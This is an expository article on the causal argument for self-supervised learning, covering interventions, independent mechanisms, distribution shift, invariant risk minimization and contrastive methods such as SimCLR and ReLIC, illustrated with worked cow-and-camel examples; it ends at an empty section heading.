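# Invariant representations and robust prediction under interventions: the causal argument for self-supervised learning

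## Causal graphs, interventions and self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. The designer chooses a task whose answers can be derived from the data itself, such as deciding whether two cropped images come from the same photograph. The task is used only to make the network learn a useful representation, which is an intermediate vector of numbers that the network computes from each input. A simpler model can then use that vector for a task people care about, such as naming the animal in the photograph, with far fewer labelled examples than it would need from scratch.

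Researchers disagree about why training on an invented task should produce a representation that is useful for real ones. One answer, from the theory of causation, is roughly that if the answer to a task depends on only part of what produced the input (the animal, say, and not the weather), then a representation whose predictions stay the same when everything else varies should still work in new settings where everything else is different. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) made this argument for images in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, and Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) made it for networks that learn to execute algorithms in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*.

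### Observing a variable and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a random term that stands for everything the model leaves out.

Take three variables that describe a collection of animal photographs. *L* is the place where someone took the picture (farm or desert), *S* is the ground under the animal (grass or sand), and *Y* is the animal (cow or camel). The place influences both the ground and the animal. The ground has no influence on the animal, so the graph is S ← L → Y and the equations are

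$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad S = f_S(L, \varepsilon_S), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, \varepsilon_Y),$$

with the three random terms ε independent of each other.

Suppose half the photographs come from farms and half from the desert. Grass appears in 90% of farm pictures and 10% of desert pictures. Cows appear at the same rates, independently of grass within each setting. A viewer who sees only a strip of grass at the bottom of a picture can infer that it comes from a farm with probability 0.9. The ordinary conditional probability of a cow, P(Y = cow | S = grass), is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

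Suppose instead that an editor goes through the whole collection and pastes grass under every animal. No camel turns into a cow. Half the pictures still come from farms, and the probability of a cow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The notation for this quantity, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, is P(Y = cow | do(S = grass)). The operation do(S = s) deletes the equation for *S*, writes S = s in its place and leaves the other equations alone; on the graph, the arrow into *S* disappears. Side by side:

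$$P(Y \mid S=s) = \sum_l P(L=l \mid S=s)\,P(Y \mid L=l)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_l P(L=l)\,P(Y \mid L=l)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an observed value of *S* is evidence about its causes, and through them about their other effects. If an intervention sets the value of *S*, that value is not evidence about the causes or their other effects. The association between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the data but vanishes under an intervention.

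Even when a variable has a real effect, observing its value and setting it can give different estimates of that effect. The running example in Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), *Causal Inference*, is a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. The programme may well help, but the raw employment gap between those who enrolled and those who did not combines its effect with the advantage the enrolled already had. Assigning people to the programme regardless of their education or motivation would isolate the programme's effect.

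### Independent mechanisms

The 0.5 above rests on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that the rule linking place to animal stayed the same while the editor was at work on the ground. The joint distribution of the photographs splits into one factor per variable,

$$P(L, S, Y) = P(L)\,P(S \mid L)\,P(Y \mid L),$$

and do(S = grass) strikes out the middle factor without touching the other two. Each factor is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes.

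Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, state the general principle: the mechanisms of a system neither influence nor inform one another. The first half means that changing one mechanism leaves the rest as they were. The second half means that knowledge of one gives no clue to another. The causal argument for self-supervised learning leans on the first half. (The word "independence" can mislead here. Grass and cows are strongly correlated in the example, and their mechanisms are independent all the same.)

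One illustration uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature may differ considerably. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same. The causal factorisation, into the distribution of altitude and the distribution of temperature given altitude, therefore has a factor that can be reused in the other country. The reverse factorisation, into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, is equally valid within each country, but neither of its factors carries over to the other.

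The principle is an assumption about the world and can fail. Wang and colleagues point out that giving a patient a treatment may also change the patient's behaviour or how the outcome is reported. The rule for the outcome then depends on whether the treatment arose naturally or somebody imposed it, and the calculation with the deleted equation gives the wrong answer.

### Distribution shift as intervention

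A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional case in which a model that predicts sepsis does well at the hospital that developed it and badly at another. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution at the second hospital and apply the standard correction, reweighting the data, but it barely helps. They then find that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, and solve the problem by calibrating the instruments.

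Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. In a covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. In a label shift, the frequency of outcomes P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at a new hospital but has identical symptoms. Butler and colleagues object that the same statistical change can have several causes, each needing its own remedy. A change in P(Y | X) might come from a new mechanism, a shift in a hidden common cause, or a change in which patients enter the records. They therefore add a node to the causal graph for the environment (the hospital, the year, the screening policy), with arrows to exactly those variables whose rules differ between environments.

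Such a shift can be described as an intervention. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable's value and remove its incoming arrows, from soft ones, which keep the arrows and replace the function. New monitoring equipment is a soft intervention on the readings. They also prove that if the mechanism of some variable other than the target changes, the distribution of the target given *all its direct causes* stays the same, whereas its distribution given other variables may change. Suppose a drought makes grass as rare in the farm photographs as it is in the desert ones. The rule from place to animal still holds, but grass no longer helps predict the animal, and the earlier 82% drops to 50%.

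*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows that, for a variable with finitely many values, some intervention leads from any conditional distribution to any other. Describing a shift as an intervention therefore rules nothing out by itself. The empirical content comes from a further hypothesis, which Schölkopf and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift. It holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms and leave the others intact. This is plausible for a new camera or a new hospital wing, but Butler and colleagues think that in medicine shifts usually affect several components at once. Some shifts also change the mechanism that determines the target. When clinicians redefined sepsis using markers of organ dysfunction instead of markers of inflammation, the meaning of the label changed, and no choice of inputs could have protected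 a model from that.

### Learning from invented labels

It is easy to invent a training task for text by hiding a word and having the network predict it from the rest. The vocabulary is finite, so the network can output a probability for each word. Images have no such finite vocabulary, and *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason vision researchers turned to comparing images with altered copies of themselves.

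SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the standard example. It makes two altered versions, or views, of each photograph in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. These alterations, called augmentations, are meant to leave the important part of the image unchanged. An encoder network f turns each view into a representation f(X). A small extra network g, discarded after training, turns f(X) into a vector z, which is used to compute the loss. Training moves the vectors closer together for two views of the same photograph (a positive pair) and further apart for views of different photographs (a negative pair).

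The usual loss for this is InfoNCE. For photograph i in a batch of K, with $z_i$ and $z_i'$ the vectors of its two views, it is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j')/\tau)}$$

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and the temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is a probability. It is the network's estimate, out of K candidates, that view $z_i'$ is the partner of $z_i$, and the loss is small when that estimate is near one. SimCLR's own variant draws negatives from both sets of views, so a batch of 8,192 photographs sets 16,382 negatives against each positive pair.

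The InfoNCE loss can be read as ordinary classification in which every image is its own class. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) trains a network on this task, called instance discrimination, to identify which image it has been given. An ordinary classifier would need a separate weight vector for every image. The 2018 method instead compares the input with stored representations of the images, and InfoNCE does the same within a batch.

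The negatives discourage collapse, which *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes as distinct inputs becoming indistinguishable. If training rewarded only agreement between positive pairs, the encoder could score perfectly by sending every input to the same vector. Under InfoNCE, a constant output makes all K similarities equal, so the fraction is 1/K and the loss is log K (about 9.0 for K = 8,192), which is no better than guessing.

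Using negatives is one of several ways to prevent collapse. BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives. They treat the two views asymmetrically by blocking the training signal on one side, and BYOL also makes one of its two encoders a slowly updated copy of the other. People were surprised that this is enough, and *ViTAMINS* (2026) still describes it with the word "surprisingly". Another family of methods, which includes VICReg, penalises representations whose coordinates vary too little or duplicate one another. In *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026) train a second network to estimate where representations crowd together, and push the encoder's outputs away from those regions. They see the tension between agreement across views and diversity across inputs as a central challenge of the field.

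Collapse also matters to the causal argument, because a constant representation is perfectly invariant. The probability of a label given a constant is the label's overall frequency, and changing the backgrounds of pictures does not change how many of them show cows. An invariant representation is therefore useful only if it also predicts something.

Researchers mostly use linear evaluation to measure how much a representation predicts. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its outputs with real labels, and report accuracy on test images. Because a linear classifier is simple, a high score means that the encoder has already made the classes easy to separate. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, SimCLR reached 76.5% in 2020. Kappiyath and colleagues report 75.57% for their method in 2026, but the networks differ, so the figures don't show which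 method is better. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so measuring accuracy under a distribution shift requires separate tests, such as ImageNet-C, a version of the benchmark with deliberately corrupted images.

### The causal argument in five steps

Mitrovic and colleagues put the two halves together as follows.

1. Hidden causes of two kinds generate each input. The targets depend on one kind, the content (the parts of the animal), and do not depend on the other, the style.
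2. By the independence of mechanisms, intervening on style leaves the distribution of the target given content unchanged. Content would therefore be an ideal representation, informative about the target and stable under any change of style.
3. Nobody observes content or style directly, so nobody can carry out do(S = s). Augmentations such as cropping and recolouring stand in for it.
4. Nobody knows the future targets either. Training therefore uses a proxy target at least as fine-grained as any of them, and instance discrimination is the finest there is. The encoder learns to predict this proxy in such a way that its predictions stay the same across augmentations.
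5. A theorem says that a representation whose predictions of the finer target are invariant under style interventions is also invariant for every coarser one. The trained representation should then serve the real tasks, including in settings where the style has changed.

Their method, ReLIC, puts step 4 into practice by adding to a contrastive loss a penalty on predictions that differ between augmentations.

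Bevilacqua and colleagues apply the same steps to algorithms in a method called Hint-ReLIC. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by comparing neighbours and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. On both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3], it first compares 2 with 1 and swaps them. On [2, 5, 1, 3], it first compares 2 with 5 and leaves them in place. The two numbers being compared are the content, since they alone determine the next step, and the rest of the list is the style. Appending numbers to the end of the list is therefore an augmentation, and the network should handle a distribution shift to lists longer than any it saw in training.

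## Why invariance to interventions can protect a predictor

All five steps depend on the claim that a predictor built on content stays reliable when style changes. Researchers first worked out this claim for labelled data, where it is easy to calculate how much relying on style harms prediction.

Suppose half the animals in a collection of photographs are cows and half are camels. The animal's visible shape indicates the right label only 80% of the time, because many of the animals are distant or half hidden. The ground indicates the right label 90% of the time, because 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Shape is the content here and ground is the style, and the two cues err independently given the label.

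A predictor's answer depends on which cue it follows only when the cues disagree. The probability that the ground is right and the shape wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that the shape is right and the ground wrong is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When the cues disagree, the ground is therefore right more than twice as often as the shape, so the most accurate predictor always follows the ground, whatever the shape.

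| Link between ground and animal | Best predictor from both cues, as trained | Predictor from shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 90% | 80% |
| Randomised | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed (90% of cows on sand) | 10% | 80% |

The reversal also makes the predicted probabilities inaccurate. When shape and ground both indicate a cow, the picture shows a cow 97% of the time in training but only 31% of the time after the reversal, while the predicted probability stays at 97%.

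### A stable rule, a stable error rate and a low one

It is tempting to sum up the last column by calling the shape predictor robust, but that word can mean three things.

A representation f(X) is invariant to an intervention if the intervention does not change P(Y | f(X)), the rule from representation to label.

Protection can also mean that the error rate stays the same, which requires the distribution of f(X) to stay the same as well. Suppose the 80% is an average over equal numbers of pictures that show the whole animal, where shape predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and pictures that show part of it, where shape is correct 65% of the time. A photographer who works in tall grass might take nine partial views for every full one. The rule from shape to label stays the same, but accuracy falls to 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%. Changing only the ground could not cause this drop for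 a representation that depends on content alone, because style is not a cause of content, but a new photographer can also change how often the whole animal is visible.

The error rate can also stay the same while the rule changes. If only one animal in ten is a cow, and shape still correctly identifies 80% of cows and 80% of camels, accuracy remains 80%. But only 31% of the pictures whose shape indicates a cow now show one, and a predictor that always answers "camel" would be right 90% of the time.

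The remaining claim, that the predictor is accurate, does not follow from either kind of stability. A constant representation has both kinds, and a predictor built on it makes the same 50% guess in every row of the table.

### The worst case and the average

The usual argument for preferring 80% accuracy everywhere to 90% where the data came from is based on the worst case. If somebody assigns the ground by coin flip, it carries no information about the animal, and no predictor can do better than 80%. The shape predictor gets 80% there and in every other row. So if randomising the ground is among the shifts that might happen, no predictor has a higher guaranteed accuracy than the shape predictor.

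Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a general version for regression. They assume that the inputs X include a subset A for which the distribution of Y given $X_A$ is the same in every environment, including the one where the model will be used. In the linear case Y is a weighted sum of the inputs in A plus noise of variance σ². Let 𝒫 be the set of all test distributions that keep the distribution of Y given $X_A$ as it was. Then the regression that uses only A solves

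$$\min_\beta \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_P\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

The reasoning is the same as for the coin flip. The regression on A has expected squared error σ² under every distribution in 𝒫. Under one of those distributions, all the other inputs are noise unrelated to anything, so no predictor can have an error below σ².

One objection is that the worst case may never occur. If the ground matches the animal at least 85% of the time in every place where people will take photographs, the shape predictor does worse than the ground predictor everywhere. Even if some places reverse the link, as in the table's last row, the ground is the better cue on average as long as fewer than one picture in eight comes from such a place.

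Rojas-Carulla and colleagues have a partial reply. They add an input that is an effect of the target, Z = γY + noise, where the coefficient γ differs randomly between environments. If γ averages zero, the invariant regression does at least as well as ordinary regression *on average* over new environments, not only in the worst one. If its average is not zero, they can guarantee this only when γ varies enough between environments. So the case for ignoring style depends on how unstable style is, which is an empirical question and will differ between cameras, hospitals and countries.

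They also acknowledge that the key assumption cannot be tested in advance. Training data can show that a relation has held in every environment so far, but not that it will hold in the next one. They believe nothing substantial can be proved about an unseen environment without some such assumption.

### Searching for the inputs that stay fixed

So far somebody has told us which cue is the content. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, show how to look for it when the inputs are a list of measured variables. They assume a linear model

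$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

in which the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment e, the noise is independent of the inputs with non-zero coefficients, and the inputs may otherwise have any distribution. If nobody intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes, the direct causes of Y satisfy this. The user needs to know which environment each observation came from, but not what was changed there.

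The method tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual noise in all environments. It returns only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. With probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error level of the tests, this output contains no false causes. This holds because the true set of causes passes the test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, the output can contain only members of that set.

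One example uses data from experiments that disable single genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in those experiments than in undisturbed cells, so its distribution is not invariant on its own. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

This guarantee makes the method conservative. Suppose the photographs come from two sites, and the ground matches the animal 90% of the time at one and 80% at the other. Any subset that includes the ground fails the test. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because half the animals are cows at both sites. The intersection of {shape} and the empty set is empty, so the method returns nothing. To return shape, it would need another site where cow-like shapes, and hence cows, are more common or rarer,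 so that the empty subset fails.

That behaviour is sensible for avoiding false claims about causes but useless for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run similar tests but, among the subsets that pass, keep the one that predicts best on held-out data, which in the example is shape. If all the environments are identical, their method keeps every input, while the search for causes keeps none. Unlike that search, their method doesn't guarantee that the chosen inputs are causes. Both methods have to search 2^p subsets of p inputs, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer a greedy search for when there are many inputs.

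### Learning an invariant representation

No subset of pixels is the shape of a cow. For images the invariant variable has to be computed from the input, and Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn it. Their method, which has the same name as the paper, looks for a representation f such that one and the same classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every training environment:

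$$\min_{f,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ f) \;\text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment e. The constraint is meant to exclude the ground. At the first site grass should make a cow 90% likely and at the second 80%, so no single classifier of the ground is best at both.

This is a hard optimisation problem, because each constraint contains another one. In the practical version f outputs the prediction itself, and a penalty replaces the constraints:

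$$\min_f \sum_e \Big[ R^e(f) + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot f) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

Here w is a number that multiplies the prediction, fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether an environment's loss would fall if all predictions became slightly more or less confident. A network that uses the ground to predict with 85% confidence is underconfident at one site and overconfident at the other, so it is penalized at both.

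Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, in an experiment much like the cows and camels. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that nobody could predict the label from the digit more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

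| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on uncoloured images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The network learned from two training environments to mostly ignore colour, even though nothing in the training identified colour as the style feature. It scored within about six points of a network trained without colour.

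The experiment favours the method, though. It has one style feature with two values, and two training environments in which that feature relates differently to the label. Colour is also a better cue than the digit only because some labels were flipped. In the photographs, if shape were right more than 90% of the time, the most accurate predictor would follow shape even in training. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection themselves, in a dialogue between two fictional students at the end of the paper. If some predictor makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training on enough varied data should approach it without help. They reply that spurious cues are often easier to learn, so a network with limited data may rely on a green background even though the animal's shape would be enough to determine the label.

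Getting from good results in training to good results everywhere takes two steps. If a representation is invariant in all environments and accurate in training, it will be accurate elsewhere, subject to the usual error bounds. The harder step is to infer invariance in all environments from invariance in the training environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves this only for linear models, and only when there are roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation (how many independent quantities it keeps). With 100 inputs and a representation of rank 10, that is about 100 environments. An attempt to find a similar condition for non-linear models failed.

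### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how much can go wrong in that second step. An example with two style cues is enough to illustrate the problem.

Suppose a classifier can use two cues, the colour of the ground and the brightness of the light. Each cue has a strength, which is how far it shifts towards the right label on average, and random noise of variance 1. At one site, colour has strength 2 and brightness has strength 1, and at the other these are swapped. Each cue's relation to the label therefore changes between the sites, but their sum has strength 3 at both, so the same classifier of the sum is best at both and is right 98% of the time. At a third site, where colour has strength 1 and brightness has strength −2, that classifier is right 24% of the time.

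Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds generally in a linear model with normally distributed features. If there are more training environments than style dimensions, every useful solution that satisfies the constraint ignores style. Otherwise, some combination of style features always looks invariant in training, and adding it lowers the training loss, so the method's optimum is the wrong predictor. The coloured digits have enough environments, with two for one style feature. Ordinary photographs presumably don't, because they have countless style features and come from a handful of known sources.

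Their non-linear result is worse. They construct a representation that outputs only content for inputs whose style resembles that of the training environments, and both content and style for all other inputs. On the training data, a predictor using this representation agrees with the ideal invariant predictor except on a fraction of inputs that shrinks exponentially with the number of style dimensions, so its penalty is close to zero. In an environment whose style is far enough from the training styles, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on almost all inputs. If the link between style and label also reverses strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

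The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not whether training a real network would produce it. Still, a small penalty is only weak evidence of invariance away from the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole range of styles, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

The table of cows and camels is still correct, and a predictor that really uses only content keeps its 80% accuracy. But we can't infer that a predictor is invariant in general because it was invariant in the environments we tried. Methods such as ReLIC rely on the same inference, with augmentations in place of environments.

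### Comparing pictures of the same thing

Environments are not the only source of information about style. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use the fact that some images are known to show the same object. Two photographs of one person wearing glasses differ in lighting, pose and image quality, and whatever differs between them cannot be what makes the label "glasses" correct. Their method penalises predictions that vary within such a group:

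$$\min_\theta \; \hat E\big[\ell(Y, h_\theta(X))\big] + \lambda\, \hat E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(h_\theta(X) \mid Y, \mathrm{ID}\big)\big],$$

where $h_\theta(X)$ is the prediction and ID identifies the object. Only a small part of the data needs an ID.

In their causal graph, the label causes the image through content and style. Given the label and the object, the distribution of content therefore stays fixed, while the distribution of style can shift. As the example with few cows showed, this protects the rule for predicting the label from content only as long as the label frequencies don't change.

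The method has two proven guarantees. The first is for logistic regression on images that depend linearly on style. With unlimited data and an unlimited penalty, the method reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large style shifts, while the worst-case loss of ordinary training is infinite. This requires at least as many grouped examples as there are style dimensions. The condition resembles the one on environments but is much easier to meet, because a pair of photographs is easier to collect than data from a new hospital. The second guarantee is for small shifts. To a first approximation, the worst loss over all style shifts of size ξ equals the ordinary loss plus √ξ times the standard deviation of the loss within groups. The penalty weight λ therefore corresponds to the size of shift the user wants to protect against.

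This protection has a drawback, as one of their experiments with photographs of celebrities shows. The task is to detect glasses. In training, the pictures with glasses are more heavily compressed, a difference people can barely see. In the shifted test set, the pictures without glasses are compressed instead. Of the 20,000 training images, 5,000 count as grouped examples.

| Method | Error, same link as in training | Error, link reversed |
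|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 65% |
| With the variance penalty | 13% | 28% |

By these figures, the penalty lowers overall error if more than about 23% of future pictures come from the reversed setting. The penalized predictor is still far from fully invariant, since its error doubles.

In a variant of this experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen copied 5,000 of the pictures with glasses, changed the compression of the copies, and added them to the training data. A model trained in the ordinary way was as vulnerable as before, because glasses were still correlated with heavy compression. Penalising differences between the model's outputs for each picture and its copy did help, and helped more than penalising differences across different photographs of the same person, because only the compression varied within a pair. Augmenting the data and penalising disagreement are thus different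 remedies, even when they use the same altered images.

What the images in a group have in common also matters. In another experiment, the task was to tell men from women. Most of the men in the training set wore glasses and the women did not, while the shifted test set reversed this. With only 500 grouped examples among 16,982 images, the penalty cut the error on the shifted test set from 39% to 24%, but raised it from 2% to 6% where the link was unchanged. Penalising variation among all images with the same label, regardless of who they showed, did not improve results on the shifted test set.

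### When the rule for the target changes

All of these methods assume that the rule that produces the target does not change. When it does, there may be no input or combination of inputs with a stable relation to the target. Requiring full invariance then discards all the information in the inputs, including what would still have been useful.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, look for a weaker, partial form of invariance. They split the probability of the label given the inputs into one part that is the same in every environment and another that may change but can be estimated without labels. This split is possible if the label causes a variable whose mechanism is stable across environments.

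Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it, at every hospital. At the hospitals in the training data the disease mostly affects older patients. At a new hospital, which has not diagnosed anyone yet, 34% of older patients test positive. If p is the share of them who have the disease, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34, so p = 0.2. Among younger patients 69% test positive, and the same calculation gives p = 0.7. The relation between age and disease has reversed, and the model can correct for it without a single diagnosis from the new hospital. In general, for a test result T and other inputs x,

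$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{E[T \mid x] - g_0(x)}{g_1(x) - g_0(x)},$$

where $g_1(x)$ and $g_0(x)$ are the average test results with and without the disease. These come from the labelled training data, and E[T | x] comes from unlabelled data at the new site.

In simulations with two classes, Goddard and Xiang changed the rule for the target so much that its coefficients went from positive in training to negative in the test environment. Their method was right about 95% of the time and an ordinary neural network about 45%. Stabilized regression, which looks for subsets of inputs with a fully stable relation to the target, was right about 50% of the time because it rarely found an acceptable subset and otherwise guessed. Goddard and Xiang built the simulation to suit their method, since it always contained a stable effect. They also tested the methods on measurements from a real optical device,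 where the task was to infer the brightness of a green light from sensors and other readings. The neural-network version of their method beat every alternative they tried in all three choices of test environment.

The method needs unlabelled inputs from the new environment, and a representation frozen after training is not updated with these. It also needs stable effects of the target, one fewer than the number of classes unless the user assumes a particular form for the probabilities. It can't help when the label changes meaning, as when clinicians redefined sepsis, because a new definition changes how the label relates to its effects as well as its causes.

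## The causal graph assumed for self-supervised learning

In the photographs so far, something tied the ground to the animal, and that tie made the ground a treacherous cue. The causal graph behind ReLIC contains no such tie. Mitrovic and colleagues assume two hidden causes, content C and style S. Both have an arrow into the input X, because both affect what a picture looks like. Content also has an arrow into every real target $Y_t$, and there are no other arrows among these variables:

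$$S \rightarrow X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y_t$$

For a classifier of dogs and giraffes, content is the parts of the animals, and style includes the background, the lighting and the properties of the camera lens. The graph encodes the assumptions that content and style generate the input, that only content matters for the targets, and that content and style are independent, so changing the style does not change the content.

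### Deriving the invariance

The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable:

$$P(C, S, X, Y_t) = P(C)\,P(S)\,P(X \mid C, S)\,P(Y_t \mid C).$$

The intervention do(S = s) deletes P(S) and puts the value s wherever S appears. By the independence of mechanisms, the other three factors stay as they were. Summing over all possible inputs X removes the third factor, because those probabilities add up to one. What remains is

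$$P^{do(S=s)}(C, Y_t) = P(C)\,P(Y_t \mid C).$$

Dividing by P(C) gives the claim that content is an invariant representation:

$$P^{do(S=s)}(Y_t \mid C) = P(Y_t \mid C) = P^{do(S=s')}(Y_t \mid C).$$

The invariance follows from two assumptions. The graph has no arrow from S to $Y_t$, so s doesn't appear in the last factor, and the independence of mechanisms guarantees that the intervention doesn't alter that factor in some other way. The invariance doesn't require the third assumption, that content and style are independent. If content influenced style, the second factor would be P(S | C), and the intervention would delete that factor instead, with the same result. The third assumption does affect how style can mislead a predictor.

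### Style without a shortcut

If style is independent of content and the target depends only on content, then $P(Y_t \mid S = s) = P(Y_t)$ for every style. These assumptions rule out a correlation between style and target, which is slightly odd in an argument about spurious correlations. For example, grass would be as common under camels as under cows. A network trained on real labels would gain nothing from looking at the ground alone, and its accuracy could not fall from 90% to 10% when the correlation between animal and ground was reversed, because there would be no correlation to reverse.

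Style can still do harm through the input X, because X is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Conditioning on a collider can make independent causes dependent. Suppose cows have dark coats (0) and camels pale ones (1), the light is dim (0) or bright (1) regardless of the animal, and the camera records only the sum of the two numbers. Knowing the light alone doesn't help us identify the animal. But a reading of 1 means either a pale coat in dim light or a dark coat in bright light, so if we know both the reading and the light, we can tell which animal it is.

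If 80% of the training pictures are bright, a reading of 1 comes from a cow four times out of five, and a predictor that guesses "cow" for every such reading is right 90% of the time overall. At a site where 80% of the pictures are dim, the same predictor is right 60% of the time. If the camera also showed the sky, the predictor could subtract the light and recover the coat exactly. Light and animal are independent at both sites. Under this graph, a predictor of a real target has to separate content from style, but it doesn't have to ignore a cue that is informative by itself.

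### The instance label and style

In instance discrimination, the proxy target for picture i is the label i, and style can help identify a picture regardless of what it shows.

Suppose a dataset has four photographs, showing a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. Animal and ground are independent, as the graph requires, but knowing either one narrows the instance label from four candidates to two. In a large collection, hardly any two photographs share a background, so the background alone may identify the right one. When two photographs have the same content, only style distinguishes them, so the instance label can't depend on content alone, the way the real targets are supposed to.

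Training on instance labels thus rewards a network for encoding style, which conflicts with the invariance requirement. Suppose someone repaints the ground at random in all four photographs. The probability that a picture with grass is the first one falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while the probability that a picture of a cow is the first one stays at 1/2. Encoding only the animal therefore meets the invariance requirement, but encoding only the ground does not. An encoder of both, which identified every photograph perfectly before the repainting, also fails because a cow on grass could now be either of the two cows. Accuracy on the proxy task therefore conflicts with invariance even when content and style are independent.

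### When content causes style

Content and style aren't independent in most collections of photographs. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, call the assumption that they are independent restrictive, because the illumination of a scene depends on the objects in it. *CLEAR* (2025), which introduces a method for separating content from style, points out that style can be irrelevant to the label in principle and still correlate with content in the training data, for instance because of health inequities.

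The graph of von Kügelgen and colleagues allows for this by adding an arrow from content to style:

$$c = f_c(u_c), \qquad s = f_s(c, u_s), \qquad x = f(c, s),$$

where $u_c$ and $u_s$ are independent random terms. Farmers keep cows on pasture, so the animal influences the ground. The reverse arrow would cause trouble, because a change of style would then change content, and two augmented views of one photograph would no longer have the same content.

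The invariance derived above still holds with the extra arrow from content to style, but style becomes informative about real targets, so a predictor can again use it as a shortcut. It also becomes harder to tell whether an encoder has ignored style. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder with InfoNCE and then tried to predict both groups from its output. The output explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every setting, as their recovery theorem predicts. It explained 6% of the variation in style when the variables were independent. This rose to 37% when the variables within each group depended on one another, and to 80% when content also caused style. The output of an encoder that keeps only content will still predict style to the extent that content does. Being able to predict the background from a representation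 is therefore weak evidence that the encoder failed to ignore style.

### A link that changes from batch to batch

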